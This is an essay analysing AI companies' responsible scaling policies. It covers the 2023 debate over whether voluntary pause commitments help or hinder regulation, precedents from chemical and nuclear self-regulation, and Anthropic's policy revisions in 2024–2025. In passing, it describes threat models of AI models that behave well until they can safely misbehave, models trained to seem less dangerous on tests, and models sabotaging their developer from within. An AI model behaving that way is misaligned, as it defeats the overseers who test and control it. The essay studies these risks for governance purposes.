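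Hubinger thought that, with enough careful engineering, researchers could already reliably test whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, but nobody could yet reliably test whether it *would* try. He therefore also wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for the missing test, to be filled once researchers could measure how well they understood a model. Governments would then require companies to pass a test of that understanding before training any model that might be able to seize control from people. A company that could not pass would have to stop, for years if necessary.

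### How a weak policy could become a weak law

Campos had included a political argument in his essay on risk management, and other critics extended it. It also has steps:

1. Campos argued that lawmakers would struggle to tell a strong version of the policies from a weak one.
2. He expected companies to promote the weak one.
3. He expected the danger to grow before governments had time to correct a bad law.
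4. Other critics added that the attention spent on conditional rules would come at the expense of direct limits on computing power or an immediate pause.

A strong version and a weak one differ in details that a minister's one-page summary might leave out. Campos pointed out that the policies did not quantify the risk under either version. Suppose that two bills both require companies to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it can. Independent testers choose the test and decide whether the safeguards work under one bill, while the company does both under the other.

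Campos expected companies to argue that pausing was unrealistic, bad for innovation and dangerous in a race with other countries. He thought policymakers would probably accept this, because the weak version seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He would have supported an extremely ambitious version as law. He complained that defenders tended to describe the ambitious version while companies could adopt a much less demanding one under the same name. Defenders could answer any criticism of the actual document by saying it was only a first version, or that nobody can expect too much from a voluntary promise.

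A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that the policies would be inadequate but "plausibly adequate as far as governments can tell", which the commenter thought would be much worse than obvious inadequacy. Hubinger replied that he shared this fear, and that it was one reason he wanted more public scrutiny of the policies.

Another commenter compared AI testing with neuroscience. Researchers who study attention can measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain, so they publish many experiments relating the two. According to the commenter, many of them privately admit that they still have no idea what attention is. AI tests might likewise produce so many numbers that officials and researchers would overestimate how well anyone understood the models. Hubinger's explicit gap is a partial answer, provided that companies and governments leave it empty until they have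 a good test.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that the policies addressed the main danger. In a comment on *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, he argued that nobody had much idea how to detect a model that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. He said companies under pressure to pass tests would train their models to seem less dangerous, and would continue until the models were powerful or widespread enough to take over. He thought a useful policy needed a clear threshold that nobody could game and that would stop AI development almost completely.

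He also disputed that Anthropic had promised a pause in any meaningful sense. Its ASL-3 security requirements were a list of measures it could carry out whenever it liked, so he could not see how they would ever stop a company that wanted to continue. Hubinger called it plainly false that the policy had no clear conditions for pausing. He accepted that the commitment was relatively weak as a pause, but pointed out that Anthropic would have to wait if its models reached ASL-3 before its security did. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this, and a participant in the discussion opened a prediction market on it.

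A law copied from the policies would also let companies continue until a test gave them a reason to stop. Some critics thought governments might have accepted the opposite rule, that a company must show the next model is safe before training it. Defenders replied that making companies test for danger already puts some of the burden of proof on them. Christiano added that critics would have to persuade governments to shift the rest, which he thought was easier when a company had said exactly what it would do than when it had only promised to be careful.

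### Competing with a pause or a limit on computing power

The main rival proposals in 2023 would have restricted training whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Others proposed a legal ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. A ceiling doesn't require a reliable test for dangerous abilities, which is a large advantage if the critics were right about the tests. However, it has to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, the ceiling would have to fall to about a ninth of its original level within two years to give the same protection.

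Hubinger objected that people who called for a pause rarely said what would end it. If they had a condition in mind, he argued, they should campaign for policies that contained it. Supporters of the letter wanted the pause to last until developers could show outside bodies that it was safe to continue, and they did not want anyone to assume that developers would ever be able to. This is close to a very strict version of Hubinger's proposal, but under the letter development would stop first and resume when someone produced the evidence, whereas under the policies it would continue until a test found a dangerous capability.

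That difference matters most to people who think the next model might be dangerous. One commenter calculated that if each tenfold increase in computing power had a 1% chance of killing everyone, each increase would kill an expected 80 million people, and he did not trust anyone's intuition that the chance was lower. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of this kind. If they did, he thought it was probably already too late, because governments had nothing close to the regulations they would need.

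Critics who complained about lost attention were partly objecting to what safety researchers were telling governments. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that ARC Evals had placed supporters of a moratorium at one extreme and itself in the pragmatic middle. The commenter argued that respected groups made a moratorium less realistic by repeatedly calling it unrealistic, and would have been more sympathetic if those groups had said that a moratorium, a licensing system or a federal agency with emergency powers would be excellent, and that company policies were useful in the meantime. Hubinger replied that he agreed. Other critics accused supporters of the company policies of dishonesty, because some privately believed that all progress towards very advanced AI should already have stopped but publicly recommended something milder.

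Karnofsky's post was partly meant to prevent this confusion. He said that he would pause if the decision were his, and that he did not want people to think he opposed a pause because he was not campaigning for one. Campos thanked him, but asked for a statement like this at the top of ARC Evals' proposal, where policymakers were more likely to see it. He also disputed Karnofsky's description of the policies as a "robustly good compromise", arguing that they were a compromise with people who worried less than Karnofsky did, and that many who worried more had rejected them.

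Karnofsky had thought the danger that governments would stop at the companies' policies was fairly small. He argued that if there was strong political support for going further than companies wanted, lawmakers would treat the policies as a minimum. Without that support, industry standards that included a conditional halt would be a major benefit.

This works only if the policies don't change how much political support there is. The critics claimed that they do, because an official who might have backed a cap on computing power could decide that the companies were already handling the problem. Neither side had direct evidence. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* cited polls suggesting considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that the support would survive the job losses and falling share prices that would follow a halt in chipmaking. Such polls could not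 show whether people wanted less regulation after learning that companies had their own policies.

### Why both sides could call the policies insufficient

Whether an insufficient policy is worth having or worth opposing depends on how it affects the chance of a sufficient one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no rules, 18% with voluntary policies and 5% with a strong law. Everyone would call the voluntary policies insufficient, since they barely reduce the risk. They would disagree only about how those policies affect the chance of getting the law.

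| Invented figures | Chance of a strong law | Risk if the law passes | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company policies | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Policies, on a defender's forecast | 40% | 5% | 18% | 12.8% |
| Policies, on a critic's forecast | 10% | 5% | 18% | 16.7% |

On these figures, the policies do more harm than good only if they push the chance of a strong law below about 19%. That threshold depends on how good the policies are. If they cut the risk to 10% by themselves, they would be worth having even if they ended all hope of a strong law. The better the policy someone has in mind, the more they can accept a lower chance of a strong law, which helps to explain why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments.

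The forecasts depended on how fast AI would progress. A legislature that revisits its rules every three years would have three chances to fix a bad law if the danger were ten years away, and none if it were two years away. Hubinger thought the speed of progress was the real source of his disagreement with Campos. But the prospect of fast progress doesn't necessarily favour the critics. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for adequate protections. He still supported the policies, partly because good regulation might take a very long time, while companies could start at once.

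They also disagreed about whether a first law makes a second one easier to pass. Hubinger cited research suggesting that American presidents tend to gain influence, rather than use it up, when they get legislation through Congress. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argued against what he called the "resource mindset", the belief that political attention is a limited stock. He argued that once a regulator exists, giving it more work is easy and abolishing it is hard. He added that new leaders care more about passing their own laws than repealing old ones.

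These are plausible reasons to expect more regulation, but weaker evidence that it would be the right kind. The presidential research is about politicians pursuing their own programmes, whereas the critics feared a first law shaped by the companies it was supposed to restrain. Another commenter expected regulators to respond to dangers when new evidence of them appeared, but to miss the ones nobody had thought of. On that view, a government could strengthen its law several times without fixing its main weakness.

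The last question was whether companies would improve their policies without being forced to. Campos asked for an example of any industry in which voluntary standards had become much stricter within five years. He could think of industries such as aviation, where it had taken decades and many crashes. Karnofsky answered that a single company can usually revise its own policy faster than a whole industry can revise a standard. This is true, but the company can also loosen its policy just as quickly.

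Christiano expected employees, governments and the public to compare the policies, find the weak points and demand better ones, so he did not rely on the companies' good intentions. One commenter thought there was little to say to people who distrusted the companies, except to wait and see. Christiano replied that outside pressure could start immediately. The commenter agreed, and added that it would be telling if the policies were still vague in a year. On Hubinger's post, a critic proposed a quicker test, asking companies to accept a condition that they did not already expect to meet. If none would, the critic argued, the policies were "a means to avoid pausing". In early 2025, a commenter returned to the same post and judged that its plan now looked less likely. He thought Hubinger's title was roughly right for policies enforced through international regulation, but wrong for voluntary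 ones.

### What each side's argument predicted

Most of these predictions are implied by the arguments, and few of the writers stated them as forecasts. If the defenders were right, we should expect that:

- within about a year, most leading developers publish policies at least as strict as Anthropic's first, without a law that requires them;
- later versions replace vague thresholds with specific tests, and add outside checks on security and on changes to the policy;
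- a company whose model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready stops and waits, even at a significant cost;
- at least one government makes the main commitments compulsory and demands more than the companies had promised;
- that government strengthens its law within a few years.

If the critics were right, we should expect that:

- companies cite their own policies when they oppose stricter bills, and prefer laws that let them set their own thresholds;
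- lawmakers pass such laws without setting a maximum acceptable risk;
- when a policy would force a long halt, the company reinterprets or weakens the requirement;
- officials who reject a moratorium or a ceiling on computing power point to the companies' policies as the reason;
- models become seriously dangerous before any government has corrected the weaknesses in its first law.

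## What other industries show about voluntary codes and later law

The disagreement in 2023 was largely about how voluntary policies would affect later regulation, and older industries offer some evidence. American chemical and nuclear companies wrote their own codes after accidents had damaged public trust in them. Researchers have since measured what the chemical code achieved, and economists have worked out when a company gains by acting before the law requires it to.

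### How acting first can stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out an economic model of how companies forestall laws. In the model, getting a law passed takes campaigners time and money, so they try only if the reduction in harm would outweigh that effort and expense. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by reducing the harm just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for, even if they do less than the law would have required.

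An invented example shows how this works. All its figures are in the same units, so harm and the cost of a campaign can be added together.

| Invented figures | Harm | Cost of campaign | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules and no campaign | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Campaigners win a law | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Companies really cut the harm | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Companies only claim to cut it | 100 | 0 | 100 |

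At first, campaigners have good reason to act, because a law would cut harm from 100 units to 40 and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily cut harm to 65, a law would remove only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Harm is then 25 higher than it would have been under the law, but the public is still 5 better off because it saves the 30 a campaign would have cost.

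If the companies only claim to have made the cut, and campaigners believe them, harm stays at 100 and the public is 30 worse off than with the law. The announcement could be identical whether or not the cut is real, so the result depends on whether anyone can verify the cut. On these figures, campaigners who can't verify it should give up only if they are at least 86% sure it is real. A reassuring name does damage if it makes people that confident without giving them any evidence.

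The threat of a law also affects how much companies do. If a scandal reduced the cost of a campaign from 30 to 10, companies would have to bring harm below 50 to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and companies released less when membership rose. But such groups can also embarrass a company directly, so fear of a law may not fully explain the drop.

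*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

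Neither side had this kind of evidence in 2023, and it favours the critics. It is a particular problem for Hubinger, who hoped that governments would impose a standard on the rest of the industry once most of it had adopted one. The experiments suggest that demand for a law may be weakest when adoption is complete. However, they can show only that people's preferences changed, not that a legislature would otherwise have acted.

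### Responsible Care

The closest precedent, in both name and design, is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, which gave each company a stake in how its rivals behaved. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

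Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. The practices specified actions rather than results. For example, the code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but members chose the amount, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

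King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions reports that American law had required from factories since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

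The evidence that members improved more slowly is not conclusive. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the code had made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that the code had not caused.

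Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found stronger evidence of harm. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a statistical method designed to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

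King and Lenox suggested that a voluntary code can create a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, and that after an accident a member can cite the code as proof that it was not careless. The worst polluters would gain the most from this protection and then be under less pressure to improve.

The association eventually tightened the programme. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had by then replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. It made outside certification of the whole programme compulsory from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. This is roughly what defenders of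 the AI policies expected, with outsiders finding the weak points and the industry responding, but it took more than fifteen years.

It is also unclear whether certification achieved much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions study is less likely to have done so, because plants report their emissions every year.

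The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, is more positive. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Figures for members alone can't show how much of the reduction the code caused.

The results may have been disappointing because auditors can check only what a code requires. If a code requires a management system but lets each company choose its own target, a plant can pass the audit without reducing its emissions. An audit of an AI company would have the same weakness if the company had promised only to run certain tests and consider the results.

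### A private inspector with a public regulator behind it

Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

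Rees attributed part of this success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the Commission an assessment of a member. The Commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A member that ignored INPO therefore risked inspection and possible shutdown by the Commission, as well as the disapproval of its peers.

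INPO also had advantages that AI companies lack. It had fewer members than the chemical association, and government regulation limited competition between power companies, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. The Commission already existed, so INPO is not an example of a voluntary code that led to a law. Its record supports having a code and a regulator at the same time much more than it supports starting with a code and hoping that a regulator follows.

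### Tobacco, oil and seat belts

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice on governing advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in other industries, including two that had misled the public about what they knew.

In 1954, when research had already linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. Research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this instead of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. Weak federal regulation then overrode tougher efforts by the states. The industry had helped to obtain a weak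 law rather than prevent one, which is closer to what Campos feared from the AI companies. Lawsuits later exposed what the cigarette makers had known. The four largest settled in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies also had early warning of the harm their products could do. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent risk assessment could have given policymakers better evidence.

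Neither example involves a code that committed companies to stop if their product proved dangerous, so neither shows whether such a code helps or hinders legislation. The examples are more useful as a warning about verification, because for decades outsiders could not compare what the companies said with what the companies knew.

Some commenters on a draft of the California report objected to these comparisons. They argued that AI companies had been more cooperative than tobacco or fossil fuel companies, since they published safety reports and scaling policies and arranged for testers to attack their models. The final version records this objection and states that the comparisons do not imply that AI companies have the same motives.

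The objection is partly right. A company that publishes evidence of its own model's dangers is doing the opposite of what the cigarette makers did, even if it also lobbies against particular bills. But outsiders learned how much the cigarette makers had concealed only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and no comparable record exists for AI companies. Their disclosures are also uneven. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% about their models' effects once in use.

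The history of seat belts is more encouraging for the defenders. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and in 1968, after nearly a decade of debate and opposition from the car industry, the US government required seat belts in all new cars. The government's road safety agency estimates that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. But Volvo had a finished device, and anyone could see whether a car had one, whereas Anthropic's first policy left the safeguards for its most dangerous models to be worked out later.

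### Which codes helped, and how far AI is comparable

None of this research directly shows that a voluntary code blocked a law. King and Lenox measured pollution, and their data can't show which chemical laws would have passed without Responsible Care. But the cases suggest what makes a code useful, both on its own and as a basis for legislation.

Voluntary codes work better when someone outside the industry can punish a company that breaks them. The nuclear regulator could do this. The chemical association had limited power over its members, partly because competition law restricts the penalties rivals can agree to impose on each other. Outsiders also need to see the results. A lawmaker can copy a specific requirement more easily than a general aim. California's building code, for instance, limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, which leaves a builder much less room for interpretation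 than "ongoing reduction" left a chemical company.

King's list of what effective programmes have in common includes outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to change the rules as a programme develops. So an AI company that amends its policy is not necessarily acting in bad faith. By these standards, Anthropic's first policy was better than Responsible Care in one important respect, because it required some safeguards to achieve a stated result. But outsiders could not check most of it, and no regulator backed it as the Commission backed INPO.

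The comparison with the chemical industry is weakest on measurement. Researchers could compare thousands of chemical plants that release pollutants every year. Only a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks, and the catastrophes those frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened. Researchers therefore have no statistical way to tell a very good policy from a very bad one, which might look just as good until it failed.

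The chemical industry also had one code for all companies, whereas each AI company writes its own. Separate codes should make it harder for a careless company to hide behind a careful one, at least from people who read them. But AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear operators did, and they can do harm far beyond the country that regulates them. Bommasani and colleagues note that buildings, pesticides and seat belts are easier to regulate because they stay within geographical boundaries.

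The size of the possible harm also affects how much companies must do to forestall a law. If every harm in the invented example were a thousand times larger and a campaign still cost 30, companies could prevent a campaign only by cutting the harm from 100,000 to about 40,030, almost exactly what the law would achieve. People convinced of the danger would have little reason to settle for less. But those who thought it remote would expect much smaller benefits from a law, and a modest voluntary policy might satisfy them.

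## How companies rewrote their own rules, 2024 to 2025

Each AI company could change its own policy, so critics watched for companies loosening a requirement just before they had to meet it. Anthropic revised its RSP three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Critics of Google DeepMind instead complained that the company had read its promises too narrowly when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

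### How to tell learning from weakening

Both sides in 2023 expected revisions. Nobody had run a policy like this before, so some of the first rules were bound to be impractical or pointless, and dropping a pointless rule is no loss to safety. Four questions help to separate a company that is learning from one that is weakening its promises:

- Reason: did the company publish one, and is it based on something the company has learned since it wrote the rule?
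- Record: did the company list the change where readers would look for it?
- Timing: how soon would the old rule have restricted the company?
- Direction: is the new requirement easier or harder to meet?

The timing of a change can be misleading, because a company about to apply a rule for the first time will read it more closely and may find real faults in it. But a company that loosens a rule at that point needs a better reason than one that does so years in advance.

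### Anthropic's version 2.0

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All its models were still at ASL-2, so no stricter requirement was about to take effect. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". The table lists the main changes and the reasons Anthropic recorded in its change log.

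| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Success on half of a list of tasks requires ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation | Abilities at that level would not need ASL-3 |
| AI research | No threshold at ASL-3 | At least ASL-3 security for a model that could replace a junior researcher or greatly speed up AI progress | Such a model could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
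| Frequency of full tests | Every three months, or at a fourfold rise in effective compute | Every six months, or at the same fourfold rise | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts, with no fixed buffer | Nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be |
| Choice of tests | Tests set out in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious |
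| Safeguards | Specific measures, some with a required result | Mostly required results, with the measures left open | The company could adapt as it learned more |

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued that the new version was weaker and vaguer. He had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience, but he said the company had replaced measurable commitments with a request for trust. He cited the self-replication threshold, which had been based on a success rate, while the comparable threshold in 2024 was the ability to automate a junior researcher's job or dramatically accelerate AI development. He warned that Anthropic could move such a threshold as its models improved, especially under competitive pressure.

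This criticism applies well to that threshold, but less well to the policy as a whole. The biological threshold became more specific. In 2023, a model crossed it if it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Under version 2.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic specified that these people would have funding and up to a year, and that it would compare them with people using only what was online in 2023. Anthropic still did not quantify "significantly". It also kept its list of the most worrying abilities confidential, although it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes.

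The new research threshold was numerical but very high. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying the growth in computing power (4.2 times a year) by the gains from better algorithms (2.8 times) and from improvements made after initial training (3 times, by an informal estimate). A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of progress at that rate to happen in one, which means growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

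If computing power kept growing at its usual 4.2 times a year, the other two sources would have to supply about 290-fold growth instead of their usual 8.4-fold, which is about 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company that waited for this might see its models change a great deal before it strengthened any safeguards. The other half of the threshold, automating a junior researcher's job, would probably be met sooner, but it depends on a judgement about what the job includes.

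Anthropic also made it harder for outsiders to work out how much warning the tests would give. Under version 1.0, they could calculate the margin and dispute the assumptions behind it, but version 2.0 dropped the figure they needed to do this. Anthropic's reason is believable, since a precise buffer with no science behind it would give false comfort. However, the company could have kept a deliberately cautious figure until it had a better one.

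### Who judged the evidence

Under version 2.0, Anthropic's staff would collect the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the model was far enough below the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models, and that the policy now left almost everything to be defined later, including the tests, the safeguards and the response to a bad result.

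Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had suggested testing such policies by imagining that a rival company adopts the same text and puts someone in charge who thinks catastrophic AI risk is nonsense. A well-written policy should still make the company behave safely, or at least make any failure to do so obvious. Version 2.0 would probably fail this test, because a sceptic could write a short report concluding that the model was safe, and the policy specifies few results in advance that would contradict the report.

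Anthropic did tighten some other procedures. It promised an outside review about once a year, although the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. It promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, which partly met what Anderson-Samways and colleagues had asked for. Employees' contracts would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic also now had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

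There is also evidence that Anthropic had learned from using the first version. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without first amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
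- In one subject, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by doubling the testing interval and to the missing buffer by dropping the buffer requirement. A company can improve its compliance record simply by relaxing each rule it breaks, so the disclosure is reassuring only if the old rules were badly designed. The testing interval may have been, because a deadline that makes staff rush a test can reduce safety. Anthropic also had little reason to change that rule merely to avoid embarrassment, since being three days late was so minor.

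Replacing the tasks is closer to what critics meant by reinterpretation. Anthropic had promised to record changes to the policy before acting on them. The company said that the listed tasks were placeholders, that the new ones were a better test, and that the old text was ambiguous about whether it had to amend the policy. Even careful readers found this text hard to interpret. One critic had accused Anthropic of quietly treating the threshold as only a warning line, but in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy, and apologised.

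Anthropic then decided that where the policy's wording was unintentionally unclear, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and try to clarify the text in the next update. The same people also decided whether to release the model, and the public might learn of their interpretation only afterwards.

### Changes missing from the change log

In its detailed change log, Anthropic openly describes many of the changes as making the policy less prescriptive, but it omits or understates some that a critic would want to know about.

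The first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to pause training. By version 2.2, in 2025, that promise was gone, and its deletion does not appear in the log, which covers every revision since 2023. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security, and to prepare staff for that possibility. It withdrew the pause commitment itself in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call its most significant yet (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

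Anthropic also changed its commitment on security against foreign governments. In 2023 it had promised that even states could not steal an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". From version 2.0 onwards, ASL-3 covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods, and excluded government programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company said it had "clarified" which attackers it meant, and argued that a model at this level would not add much to what states with such programmes could already do. The older promise was more demanding because it covered every state, including the most determined, though its wording was vague and some readers considered both versions too vague to rank.

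Anthropic also changed what a released model had to withstand. In 2023, expert testers had to be unable to get information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse" after at least many dozens of hours on each subject. Later versions set no number of hours and required that attackers be highly unlikely to consistently get information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. Those tools could presumably include other companies' models, which Anthropic had deliberately left out of the comparison in 2023. The looser comparison applied only to whether the safeguards were good enough. To decide whether a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic kept 2023 online resources as the baseline.

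Anthropic justified some of the changes in version 2.0 better than others. It gave convincing reasons for testing less often and for abandoning a buffer it could not measure, and no model was close enough to ASL-3 for the timing to look suspicious. For the changes on the financial promise and state attackers, it either gave no reason or presented a narrower promise as a clarification.

### The promise to define the next level first

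In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always have rules for its next model. It was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds when it published version 2.0 of the policy.

Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so defining each level as a package added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

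In the same revision, Anthropic delivered part of what it had promised. It added a biological threshold above the existing one, for a model that could help a team with the skills of new PhD biologists approximate a world-class state weapons programme. It also split its AI research threshold in two and required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated progress. But it described ASL-4 security only as protection against theft by states, and left the other safeguards for a later update.

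Anthropic kept the promise only in part. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it had defined the next dangerous abilities, tested the model and ruled out a need for ASL-4. However, the original deadline was before training, which was probably well under way by 31 March. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the company had released the model without meeting a requirement it had once set itself. A defender could reply that the 2023 promise did not clearly cover Opus 4, because Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, only that it could not rule this out.

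Anthropic openly recorded that it had withdrawn the promise, and it is reasonable to think that dangerous abilities in different areas do not all arrive together. But the company could have defined the next danger in each area separately, which is largely what it then did. The timing also counts against Anthropic, because it dropped the promise just as it was about to matter. The company has since said that it left the later levels largely undefined on purpose.

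### The security change eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It changed only a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May.

In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 it promised to control only "basic" insider risk, and excluded both sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. "Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill, and covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

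The new wording does not require Anthropic to guard against an engineer who works on those systems every day and decides to sell the weights without any government's help. The old wording very probably did. The company still listed employees among the attackers it would defend against, but it excluded those best placed to steal a model. It did not say how many people this was, though it called the number capable of theft relatively small.

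Anthropic explained in the change log that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to cause that than theft was. It said the danger from automated AI research came from models sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft. A few employees who could steal a model therefore made little difference to the risk.

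This argument is coherent but incomplete. An insider who steals a model can publish it online, and then large numbers of people have it without safeguards. Anthropic cannot undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak in its own service. Theft may still be much less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic published no estimate of either, though Campos had asked for both estimates in 2023.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard at the last minute, and said that many employees might have the kind of access the footnote described. Months earlier, a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had doubted that the company would keep its original ASL-3 security commitments.

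Of all Anthropic's revisions in this period, this one looks most like weakening. Anthropic openly recorded and explained the change, but it made a requirement easier to meet eight days before releasing the first model that needed it. It also cited no new evidence. The biological argument would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote the security standard and did not exclude these insiders. The company may have noticed the problem only when it came to apply the standard in detail, or it may have been unable to meet the old wording in time, and the public has no way to tell which.

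### What ASL-3 required in practice

ASL-3 still required substantial safeguards under the narrower insider rule. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its latest model before Opus 4, had not needed these safeguards. The company had started building them anyway because it expected a later model to need them, much as Christiano had predicted in 2023.

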